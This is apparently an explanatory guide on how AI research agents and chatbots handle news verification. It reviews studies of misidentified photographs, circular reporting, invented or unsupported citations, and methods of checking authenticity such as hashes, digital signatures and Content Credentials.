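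An experienced checker might well choose most of those methods, so a reader could not have spotted the invention from the list alone. Chatbots that researched for longer, using Deep Research or a similar mode, declined fewer questions, but their extra answers were not necessarily correct.

Because all ten photographs were genuine, the test can't show how often chatbots catch a fake or a false caption. A program that called every picture real would have scored perfectly on authenticity.

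### Full Fact's trial

In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began testing chatbots on false claims from the current news. Its reporters asked the chatbots a neutrally worded question about a claim just before publishing their own findings, then asked again afterwards. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, all through an API, the interface developers use to connect their software to a model.

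In the first five months, Full Fact listed 39 major errors. A single entry may cover several chatbots that got the same item wrong. The table sorts the entries by type of item.

| Kind of item | Errors before the fact-check | Errors after it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine pictures and footage | 11 | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro identified a religious procession in Poland as a protest in Southampton |
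| AI-generated, edited or otherwise faked pictures and footage | 14 | 3 | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window |
| Fiction | 2 | 0 | ChatGPT identified a video game clip as real footage of Israeli missile defences |
| Statements and documents | 6 | 1 | Grok treated an unrelated lease notice as evidence of government planning |

A checker can expose a false caption on genuine footage by finding an older copy or the exact location. But an AI-generated picture may not show a real event, so the checker has to find out who made it or look for signs of generation. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks, so a chatbot that could recognise every AI picture would still leave most of that checking to be done.

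Some answers confused miscaptioned footage with AI-generated footage. Gemini 3.1 Pro called a video of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, but it was a real video from 2020 with a false caption. A user who believed this answer would have been right to distrust the post, but for the wrong reason, and might then have dismissed other genuine footage of the fire.

OpenAI and Google objected to the trial, and X did not respond. OpenAI told Full Fact that access through the API is not the typical ChatGPT experience, and that the reporters had given the models links to social media posts instead of the picture or video files. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that few people use them through a developer channel. It also retested the claims on the Gemini website and said that Gemini consistently debunked them there.

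OpenAI's point about links is serious, because a model that can't open a post has only the address and the question, so its wrong answer doesn't show how well it interprets pictures. Some of the answers do look like guesses made without seeing the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro described an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan as "the back of a bus", and ChatGPT described it as "the East Lancs car boot sale". But a chatbot that can't see a picture should say so, and a user with a suspicious post is likely to paste the link.

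Google is right that two of its three models were old, but Gemini 3.1 Pro belonged to the company's newest generation when the trial's results appeared. It made errors in seven of the 33 entries from before publication, compared with ten for Gemini 2.5 Pro and eleven for Gemini 2.5 Flash. That suggests some improvement, if all three models received the same questions.

The retest is weak evidence because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company. By then the charity's articles were available to any chatbot that could search the web, so the retest can't show what the Gemini website would have answered on the day each claim spread. The objection to developer access matters for ordinary users, but developers use the same kind of access to build research agents.

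### What 39 errors can show

Full Fact did not publish the number of questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Assuming the 33 entries from before publication each concern a different claim, at least one chatbot went wrong on half the claims if the reporters asked about 66, and on 5 percent if they asked about 660. The reporters also chose claims they were already checking, which are more likely to be false or confusing than the average post.

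The list does show that chatbots from several companies can make the same error. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and ChatGPT all accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth supposedly from the Artemis II mission.

Grok made errors in 23 of the list's 33 entries from before publication, and ChatGPT in nine. These counts allow a rough comparison if every chatbot received every question.

DFRLab, a research group that studies online disinformation, examined Grok's 312 replies to users who asked about one AI-generated video in June 2025 (*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, 2025). The video supposedly showed Tel Aviv's airport in ruins. Before X displayed a community note (a correction written by users) under the post, 31 percent of the replies said the damage was real. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute.

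The 31 percent figure comes from one video and an older version of Grok, so it is not a general error rate either. But it shows that asking a chatbot once is a poor test, because another user with a similar question could get the opposite answer.

DFRLab also found that Grok accepted an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv as real, basing its answer on reporting from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports could support the claim that Iran had attacked Israel, but not that this video showed an attack. A research agent could easily make the same mistake.

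### After a fact-check is online

Many answers improved after Full Fact published its findings. Every chatbot that had described the fake Ryanair picture as real corrected its answer, and so did those that had misidentified a Green Party campaign video in Bengali as an election celebration. Grok cited Full Fact's article when it corrected its answer about an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances, and a Gemini model did the same for a false story about a confrontation in the House of Commons.

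Gemini 3.1 Pro still misdated a September 2025 march to May 2026, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. In DFRLab's case, Grok began citing the community note within about a minute of the note's first known appearance and used it 67 times to reject the airport video, but some later replies still treated the video as real.

ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) shows how heavily a chatbot can draw on one fact-checker. ASL19 counted Grok's mentions of Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, around the start of the war in Iran. They rose from three on 27 February 2026 to 147 the next day, and reached 560 by 8 April. These counts don't establish how many of the replies were correct. ASL19 also cites a survey in which 14.6 percent of fact-checking organisations blocked AI crawlers and another 22.6 percent did not know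 whether they did.

Finding and repeating a published fact-check is useful, but it is a different skill from investigating a picture. An agent that receives a new picture during a breaking story has no published fact-check to find, just as the chatbots had none when Full Fact tested them before publication.

### Genuine footage with the wrong place or date

A chatbot can accept a false caption or replace a true one with a false one. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) describes an example of the first error. In March 2026, someone posted a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station with a caption placing it in Tel Aviv, and Grok agreed with the caption. Grok also repeatedly called a genuine photograph of the same fire AI-generated. Full Fact matched the video to a clip the BBC had used and located the street shown in the photograph.

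In Full Fact's trial, ChatGPT gave a more detailed wrong answer about the Glasgow video. It reported a match with footage first posted by an Israeli outlet on 26 October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv. Such details make an answer look researched, but a reader has to open the supposed original to check the match.

The second kind of error can discredit people who have told the truth. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) describes a picture of Mariam Dawwas, an emaciated nine-year-old, taken by a photographer for the news agency AFP in Gaza City on 2 August 2025. Grok identified the child as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen in 2018. Users then accused the French politician Aymeric Caron, who had posted the picture, of spreading disinformation. Grok eventually acknowledged the error but repeated it the next day. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, also placed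 the picture in Yemen, although Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles.

Journalists have documented similar errors with other genuine pictures:

- An Associated Press photographer took a picture of a girl begging for food in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. Grok dated it to 10 August 2014 and placed it in Iraq. DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced it to the agency with a reverse image search.
- A video from Bondi Beach in December 2025 showed a bystander confronting one of the attackers in a shooting. According to AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*, Grok identified it as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree.
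- Footage from Minab, in southern Iran, showed a school after a missile strike on 28 February 2026. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) reports that Grok attributed it to a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan.

Three of these wrong answers, for the two Gaza photographs and the Minab footage, name a similar earlier event. The search method the Tow Center observed would explain these errors, because a description of a starving child or a damaged school also fits older events with far more pages about them. The method doesn't explain the palm tree error as easily.

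The wording of a question may also affect the answer. ASL19 found that when users asked in English about an AI-generated video of falling missiles, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel. When they asked in Arabic, it linked the same video to Gaza. Alex Mahadevan, director of the media literacy project MediaWise, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what a picture shows partly from the words of the question. Mahadevan recommends asking Grok to describe only what is visible instead of asking whether the picture is real.

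Chatbots also make mistakes about AI-generated pictures. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) reports that Google's AI Mode called a picture of the Philippine politician Elizaldy Co authentic, although its creator had made it with Google's own image generator. But in five tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, Gemini recognised every picture from the Nano Banana Pro generator, even without its watermark. NewsGuard also found that chatbots seldom mention their limits. In 2.5 percent of tests, ChatGPT disclosed that it could not detect AI-generated content. Gemini did so in 10 percent and Grok in 13 percent.

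### Text questions and newer models

Chatbots do much better on written news questions than on news pictures. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 test in which six chatbots answered multiple-choice questions that researchers wrote each day from that day's BBC reports. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 percent correctly and Grok 4 95.0 percent. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) also found that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia.

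These tests were easier because a BBC report containing the answer was already online, in words a search engine could match, and because the multiple-choice format included the correct answer among the options. A new picture may have no article about it. Developers therefore can't infer from a high score on text questions that an agent will identify news footage reliably.

Neither the Tow Center nor Full Fact included GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models in these tests. IBTimes UK's more recent *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (September 2026) compares chatbots' responses to one altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping. Grok repeatedly called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot answered that the evidence was insufficient. One photograph isn't enough to rank the chatbots, and this comparison doesn't test whether they can recognise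 a genuine picture with a false caption. Bellingcat's October 2026 test included Gemini 4 Argon but covered only identifying locations.

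## Tracing a claim to the source it came from

A written claim usually reaches an agent through other people's pages, so attributing it means tracing it back through those pages to its source. In the Callow Mill case, the claim traces back from the news page to the council engineer's notice, and then to the inspectors, the only people who had seen the cracks.

A claim can change at every step of such a chain. One writer rounds a number, leaves out a date or turns a possibility into a fact, and the next writer copies the result. Working back to the inspectors' report would show what they found and when, and whether other pages about the bridge depend on the same inspection.

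### Working upstream

An agent can trace a claim from the page it has read as follows:

1. Copy out the claim in the page's own words, with any number, name or quotation. Writers who paraphrase a source tend to keep these details, so they make good search terms.

2. Look for an attribution in the passage, such as "the council said" or "according to a study". It can name the next source even if the page has no link to it.

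3. Follow any link in the passage and look for the claim on the page it leads to. Some links lead only to a home page, or to an article on the same subject that doesn't contain the claim.

4. Search for quoted words in quotation marks. Copiers often shorten quotations, so a version with more of the speaker's words is probably closer to the original. A recording or full transcript is better still.

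5. Read the byline and any notes at the foot of the article. The name of a news agency such as Reuters or AP, or a note that the article first appeared elsewhere, suggests that another organisation supplied some or all of the text. Under a staff reporter's name, look for what the reporter did. "Told this newspaper" suggests an interview, while "said in a statement" suggests a press release that other newspapers also received.

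6. Check the dates. A page can't be the source of a claim if the claim appeared there later than on the page that supposedly copied it.

7. Open the upstream page, make sure that the claim means the same thing there, and start again from that page.

The search succeeds when it reaches someone with first-hand knowledge, such as a witness, the person who made a measurement or the office that issued a record. Often it ends earlier, because a page gives no source or a link is dead and no archive holds a copy. The agent should then name the last source it reached and report that it could trace the claim no further. It should not fill the gap with a plausible source, which may not exist. The search can also lead back to a page the agent has already read.

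### Circular reporting

In circular reporting, publications take a claim from one another until it seems to have independent support. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to add that it was also known as a "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had invented. *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark* (Walsh, 2014) quotes the journalist Eric Randall's account that, about a year later, Breves searched for the name and found it on hundreds of websites about coatis.

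According to *Brazilian aardvark*, a copy of Wikipedia's later article about the case, the name also appeared in four British newspapers and in books from the University of Chicago and the University of Cambridge. Anyone who doubted the name could then have found it in respectable publications. But the article reports no online mention of the name before Breves's edit.

Wikipedia's editors removed the name after Randall's account appeared in The New Yorker in May 2014. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper about Wikipedia, notes that new appearances of the name still sometimes prompt editors to discuss restoring it, since reliable publications use it. The Signpost also describes how an anonymous editor added a name meaning "hairy bush fruit" to Wikipedia's list of Chinese names for the kiwifruit. The Guardian repeated the name, and the Wikipedia article then cited The Guardian as its source.

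An agent that counted sources would grow more confident in such a claim each time it was repeated. Dates can reveal circular reporting, but *Circular reporting*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the subject, points out that web pages change quickly and often don't show when they were last updated. Wikipedia is easier to check because it keeps the earlier versions of its articles. An agent can find the edit that introduced a claim and see whether the editor cited anything. If the source now cited is newer than that edit, the claim came from somewhere else.

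The pages about the coati also show how to recognise a shared origin. Walsh's post and the Wikipedia article both say that "about a year later" Breves "searched online for the phrase". Walsh was quoting Randall, so the Wikipedia article's version probably comes from Randall too. The two pages therefore contain one account of the hoax, which depends on Breves's own word. The absence of earlier mentions is separate evidence, because it does not depend on anything Breves said.

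### Counting roots instead of pages

Randall's account is probably the evidence root (the original report) behind both pages about the coati. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats two sources, even from different publishers, as independent only if their support comes from separate acts of gathering evidence, such as two interviews or two measurements.

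Suppose five news sites print one agency's report that a factory has closed. Before reading it, an agent gives the closure a 50 percent chance, and such a report is nine times as likely to appear if the factory has closed as if it hasn't. After one report, the odds of closure are 9 to 1, or 90 percent.

If five reporters had investigated separately, with the same reliability and no shared source of error, the odds would be 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1. Five copies of one agency report leave the odds at 9 to 1. Once the agency has sent the report out, its customers print it whether or not it is true, so the copies add no evidence about the factory beyond the report itself.

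A copy can include new evidence. If a local editor phoned the factory before printing the report, that call is a second root. Independence also depends on the exact claim. Two reporters who separately interview the same spokesman are two witnesses to what he said, but they may have no knowledge of their own about whether it is true.

Zhao, Hao and colleagues list several signs that sources share a root:

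- The wording is almost the same.
- The sources give identical specific figures or quotations.
- They credit the same agency or company statement.
- They are channels of one organisation, or they draw on one dataset.

An article reporting only that "multiple outlets" have the story adds no independent source. Identical figures don't necessarily mean that one article copied another, because two reporters at the same football match will give the same score. A shared mistake, such as the same misspelt name, is better evidence of copying. Scholars also use shared mistakes to work out which manuscripts of an ancient text descend from a common copy.

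Language models can give too much weight to repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event. The researchers attributed one table to a government agency and the other to a social media user, and the models generally favoured the agency's answer. When the user's table appeared twice, preferences shifted towards it by an average of 30 percentage points, and all the models favoured it.

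Attributing the two copies to different users produced a shift of 34 points, only slightly more. But when one table carried the names of both users, the shift was 6 points. So the models responded mainly to repeated text and much less to the number of people behind it. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. These were older models that had to pick an answer without reasoning first, so current agents may be less susceptible.

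Extra copies of a document help little even when nothing contradicts them. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), models given up to five copies of one document generally answered no more accurately than with a single copy. The only significant gain was three or four points for the smallest model when it had two or three copies. An agent should therefore lose little by removing copies before it weighs its evidence, provided it keeps the original and any page that adds its own reporting.

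### An audit of 256 correct answers

In an October 2026 study, Zhao, Hao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, a public search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. Every answer had already passed the service's own check for correctness. They applied a series of tests to each answer's main claim and citations, stopping at the first failure.

| First failure | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
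| No valid citation | 23 | 9.0% |
| Only one source | 4 | 1.6% |
| Several pages with one evidence root | 85 | 33.2% |
| Overlooked a conflict between sources | 32 | 12.5% |
| Mentioned a conflict but not which source took which side | 16 | 6.3% |
| Misstated what the sources agreed on | 9 | 3.5% |
| Weighed the sources badly | 2 | 0.8% |
| No failure | 85 | 33.2% |

A third of the answers cited several pages that all traced back to one original source. After 27 answers failed earlier tests, 37 percent of the remaining 229 failed the test for independent original sources. An evaluation that checked only whether the answers were right and had citations would have missed the problem.

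All 256 answers were correct, so the 33.2 percent is not an error rate. One root can also be enough. If a user asks when a company changed its name, the official register settles it, and a second source adds little. But several links suggest to a reader that several people established the fact independently. When every page the search found has the same root, the agent can't cite a second root, but it can tell the reader that all the reports come from one announcement.

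The audit covers one service and mainly Chinese material, so the rate may differ elsewhere. These answers are also hard to judge. For a separate benchmark, Zhao, Hao and colleagues built test cases and had leading models label them, but human experts discarded 332 of the 1,718 cases because they disagreed with the models' labels. The researchers also trained a model to reward better use of sources.

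### Naming the wrong source

An agent's citation can fail in three ways. The source may not exist, the text may have come from a different source, or the source may be the right one but not support the claim. A working link rules out only the first failure.

The Tow Center, which later ran the photograph test described above, ran an early test of whether AI tools could name the source of a text. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in February 2025 the center took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, which had to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address. The testers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

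The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 responses.

The tools failed in different ways. DeepSeek attributed 115 of its 200 excerpts to the wrong source. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages, sometimes even when it had identified the article correctly. Some tools cited a reprint instead of the original. For three of ten Texas Tribune articles, Perplexity Pro cited copies on other sites, although Perplexity had a partnership with the Tribune. A reprint may fully support the claim, but it can hide who did the reporting.

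The tools have changed since the test, the testers ran each query only once, and some publishers blocked some of the tools' crawlers. A blocked tool could still have declined to answer, but most of the tools rarely did. The larger studies from 2026 measured invented sources and missing support, so they don't show how much better newer tools are at naming the original publisher.

### Sources that do not exist

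Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that AI systems cite. The first part of the study used ten systems' answers to 100 research questions. The paper gives 53,090 addresses for this part, but its counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The second part used 168,021 addresses that three models cited in answer to experts' questions in 32 fields.

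Rao and colleagues looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, and classed it as stale if the archive held a copy and as invented if it didn't. In the first part, between 5.4 and 18.5 percent of each system's links were dead, including 3.0 to 13.3 percent classed as invented. In the second part, 8.2 percent of all links were dead.

Separating stale links from invented ones helps a developer choose a remedy, because a fresher index would help only with the stale ones. Most of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked, which suggests that it found real pages through an outdated index. But none of the dead links from four of OpenAI's simpler search models had an archived copy.

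Rao and colleagues call their figures for invented links lower bounds, but this is doubtful because web archives miss many real pages, and a page that disappeared before anyone archived it would count as invented. Their comparison of deep research agents with ordinary search models is also weaker than it looks. The agents invented 10.7 percent of their links and the search models 4.8 percent, but almost three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5 percent, a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

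Dead links are easy to catch before the user sees them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests an address and looks it up in the archive, then had them answer 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also reports that 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's final links were invented, which conflicts with its 0.6 percent dead-link rate, so the exact improvement is uncertain. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged.

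Invented sources also appear in documents that an agent may read. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. Some real references fail to match any database because of spelling or indexing errors, so the researchers measured how much the unmatched share had risen since before language models came into wide use. By August 2025 the increase ranged from 0.21 to 1.91 percent of references across the four collections of papers. They estimate that the collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025 if the trend up to August continued.

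Zhao, Wang and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their journal versions, and estimate that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained after publication. An agent that trusts a journal article's reference list could therefore search for a study that doesn't exist.

Other researchers have identified individual papers that cite invented references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 computational linguistics papers from 2024 and 2025 with at least one invented reference. Half of these papers came from one 2025 conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) identifies 30 invented references in 14 computing education papers after manual checks. At one conference, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

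Zhao, Wang and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, even without a record of the work itself. This is reasonable for obscure publications, but an invented title would also pass if several authors had copied it from one another. An agent should look for the work itself, or for a catalogue entry from its publisher or a library.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

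A citation error is hardest to notice when the source is real and relevant but doesn't contain the claim. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes how Claude summarised a 2018 paper as proving that poetry boosts memory by 27 percent. Illingworth had co-written the paper and knew that it did not study memory. It analysed poems about environmental change that people had written in community workshops. A link to the paper would have worked, and its title mentions poetry.

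*Cited but Not Verified* measures how common this is. It gave 130 research questions to 14 models. For each cited sentence, it checked whether the link worked, whether the linked page was on the same topic, and whether the page supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
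| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More searching made the models' citations less reliable. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls, such as searches, the cited pages supported 78.6 percent of its claims. With up to 150 calls, they supported 16.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80.0 to 57.9 percent over the same range. The links still worked and the pages stayed on topic, so a reader who checked only those two things would not have noticed the decline.

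The scoring probably makes support look rarer than it is. If a link came at the end of a passage, the study applied it to all the preceding sentences without links, though it may have been the source for only some of them. The study also checked each sentence against one page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combined facts from two pages could fail against both. Longer searches may produce more such sentences, which would explain part of the decline.

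In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found a much lower failure rate in the short summaries that Google places above its search results. In March and April 2026 they ran 55,393 popular searches, collected 7,583 summaries and divided them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0 percent of the claims. 7.0 percent were missing from the pages, and for 4.1 percent, a page contradicted the claim or the pages disagreed with one another. One summary stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to the cited page, the mission only loops around it.

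The two studies' rates are not directly comparable. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery accepted a claim if any of the pages cited in the summary supported it, even in broader terms. They also left out social media pages, including YouTube, the site the summaries cited most often, so they may have missed support for some claims.

They also found that a source's credibility had little to do with whether it supported the claim. Choosing better publishers would therefore not solve the problem. The agent has to compare its sentence with the passage it cites.

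In many research agents, the model that writes the report has never seen the passage a claim came from. One model searches, another takes notes and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to the game of telephone. They checked sentences from each model in three open-source systems against the material that model had received. Models that summarised one document at a time had error rates between 0.9 and 14.9 percent. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, a model that summarised all the documents from a search at once made mistakes in 62.0 percent of its sentences.

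Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. About 31 percent of the orchestrator's errors were statements with no basis in its material. The rest were citation errors, such as leaving out a link or relying on a note that had none. These figures come from only 20 research questions, and the automatic judge agreed exactly with human labels on 76 percent of 50 test sentences. Even so, keeping the original passage attached to each note until the report is finished seems a practical precaution.

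### Citing a readable page and naming the original

Tracing claims to their original sources might make answers less useful. The original may be a scanned table, a paywalled article or a transcript in a language the reader doesn't know, while a good news report explains the same finding in a few paragraphs. The reporter may also have found a mistake in the original. A reader who wants to understand the finding is often better off with the news report.

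But an agent can link to the readable page and still name the original. In the Callow Mill case, it could have linked to the local news site and written that inspectors found cracks in two piers, according to a 2011 council notice reprinted there. The user could then have seen from the date that the closure might be over. Naming the original is most worthwhile for figures, quotations and claims that the user may act on.

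The agent should also make clear which of the two it has read. If it has read only the news report, it should link to that report and write that the report attributes the finding to the council. Citing the notice directly would imply that the agent had read it, and the notice might differ from the report.

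## Checking that a source is genuine and unaltered

An agent can trace a claim to the right document and still be reading a forged or altered copy. In *Providing Grounds for Trust*, MacNeil separates these two problems into a record's identity (whether the named author really wrote it) and its integrity (whether anyone has altered it since, and whether the change affected its essential character).

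The wording of the Callow Mill page is intact, but the page fails on identity because the named reporter didn't write it. A screenshot of the council's own notice with "2011" changed to "2026" would fail on integrity, because the council wrote the notice but didn't date it 2026.

According to InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002), a record keeps its integrity as long as the message it was meant to communicate is unaltered, even if some of the file's bits change. A copy of an email may need only the text, the names and the date, while a copy of a map must also keep its colours and layout. By this standard, the plain text that an agent extracts from a council notice can be a faithful copy, but text extracted from a table probably isn't if it has lost the column headings.

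### Form, custody and consistency

The oldest tests are based on a document's form. MacNeil explains that scholars of medieval documents started with features they could examine only on the original, such as the layout, ink, lettering and seals. They also looked at the parts of the text, including the names of the author and addressee, the date, the subject and the signatures. Electronic records have similar features, such as an email header or a digital time-stamp.

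An agent can compare a doubtful notice with others from the same office to check whether its reference number, job titles and closing words follow the usual pattern. If they don't, that is a reason to look further, although offices sometimes change their templates. A match is only weak evidence that the notice is genuine, because anyone can copy a letterhead and a language model can easily imitate an office's style.

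Archivists therefore also ask who has kept the record. They presume a record is authentic if its creator relied on it in ordinary business. For electronic records, InterPARES calls for evidence that the creator met certain conditions, such as controlling who could change or delete the records. The more of these conditions the creator met, the stronger the presumption.

If the presumption of authenticity is weak, archivists examine the record itself. They compare it with copies kept elsewhere, look for it in a register of incoming and outgoing mail, study logs of changes, or ask a trusted third party. Some of these methods have close equivalents on the web. An archived capture is a copy kept elsewhere, a ministry's list of its press releases is a kind of register, and Wikipedia's edit history is a log of changes.

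*The Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records* points out that authentication shows that a record is authentic when it is checked, but not that it stays authentic. If an agent checked a page in March, it can't rely on that check for the version it opens in June.

The remaining traditional test is consistency. A letter contradicts itself if it mentions a meeting "next Tuesday" and gives a date for it that fell on a Friday. Finding a contradiction is more informative than finding none, since a careful forger will avoid them, but honest writers also make mistakes with dates.

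### The Berkeley Protocol

OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020) applies similar tests to online material. The UN human rights office wrote it with the University of California, Berkeley, for people who investigate war crimes and human rights violations. It divides verification into three analyses and tells investigators to compare the results:

- Source analysis covers who created or uploaded the item, what else they have posted, who pays them, and how soon after the event they wrote. If an account claims to report from a country, do its other posts suggest that its owner is there?
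- Technical analysis looks for signs of alteration in the file, its metadata and the code of the web page.
- Content analysis compares what the item shows or states with facts that others can verify, such as the weather on a certain day or the rank of a commanding officer. It includes working out the place and time of a picture, as well as checking for contradictions and missing parts.

Under the protocol, an unknown author doesn't usually prevent investigators from authenticating an item, because they can use other evidence. If a platform has removed the metadata, they should look for another way to verify the file. An incomplete video can still be evidence, although the missing part may reduce its weight. An agent that rejected every item with a gap like these would discard a great deal of genuine eyewitness footage.

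OHCHR also tells investigators to save at least the page's address, its HTML code and a full-page capture showing the date and time if the page is to be used as evidence in court. Ideally, they should also keep the embedded pictures, the metadata, the collector's name and a hash value, which allows others to detect later changes. A research agent could save most of this for every page it cites, so that readers could see what it had read even if the page later changed.

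In its advice on storage, OHCHR uses "authenticity" to mean only that an item has not changed since it was collected. A forged memo would be authentic in this sense if it had not changed since an investigator saved it.

### How a hash reveals changes

A cryptographic hash is a fixed-length value that a program calculates from all the bits in a file. It works as follows:

1. The investigator runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters.
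2. The investigator records the hash somewhere that nobody can quietly change it.
3. Anyone who later receives a copy runs the same function on it and compares the two hashes.

Even a tiny change to a file produces a completely different hash. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, a number with 78 digits, so two different files will practically never match by accident. No one knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, either. Many archives still use an older function, MD5, to detect accidental damage, but researchers can construct pairs of different files with the same MD5 hash, which is why OHCHR tells investigators to follow the current standard.

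A matching hash shows that the file is the same as the one that produced the recorded hash. It doesn't show who made the file, or whether it was genuine to begin with. If a forger can replace both the file and the recorded hash, the comparison won't detect the forgery.

A different hash shows only that some bits have changed. When a social media platform compresses a photograph, it changes the file's hash but not the scene, and a news page may produce a new hash on every visit because its advertisements change. To check whether an article has changed, an agent should compare the passage it cited, not the hash of the whole page.

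### How a signature identifies the signer

A digital signature is made using a hash and a pair of keys. The signer keeps one key private and publishes the other. Signing software calculates the file's hash and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. A checker calculates the hash again and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches it.

RSA, a widely used method, shows the arithmetic on a small scale. The signer chooses two secret prime numbers, here 3 and 11, and publishes their product, n = 33, together with a second number, e = 3. The private key is d = 7, because e × d = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. If the file's hash is h = 4, the signature is

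s = hᵈ mod n = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16,

where "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33. A checker who knows only n and e calculates

sᵉ mod n = 16³ mod 33 = 4,

which matches the hash. If someone had altered the file so that its hash was 5, the check would fail. To sign the altered file, a forger would need d, and the known way to find it is to split n into its prime factors. That is easy for 33, but real keys commonly use numbers with more than 600 digits. Real systems also process the hash further before signing it.

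The checker still needs to know whose public key it is, and can find out from a certificate. This is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that the key belongs to a named person, company or device. The checker's software has a list of trusted authorities and can look up whether the authority has since revoked the certificate.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. FADGI warns that anyone who steals the key can sign misleading information about any file, and that these signatures will pass the usual checks until the authority revokes the certificate.

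Some signatures also include a time-stamp from a separate trusted service. It shows that the file existed by the stated time, but the file may be older. For example, a photograph taken in 2015 could have a genuine time-stamp from 2026.

### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials attach a signed history to a picture, video, recording or document. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose members wanted different cameras, editing programs and websites to be able to read the same record. C2PA (2025) and its online C2PA explainer describe the process:

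1. A camera or program creates a list of statements about the file, called assertions. One must describe what happened to the file, such as "created" or "edited". Another must contain a hash of the content, which ties the record to that particular file. Others may name the device, the place or an AI tool.
2. The software collects the assertions in a "claim" and signs it with a private key.
3. It stores the signed record in the file, or stores it online with a way of finding it again.
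4. If someone edits the picture with compatible software, that software adds a new signed record and lists the earlier version as an "ingredient".
5. A checker's software recalculates the hash, tests the signature, and looks up the certificate on C2PA's list of trusted authorities.

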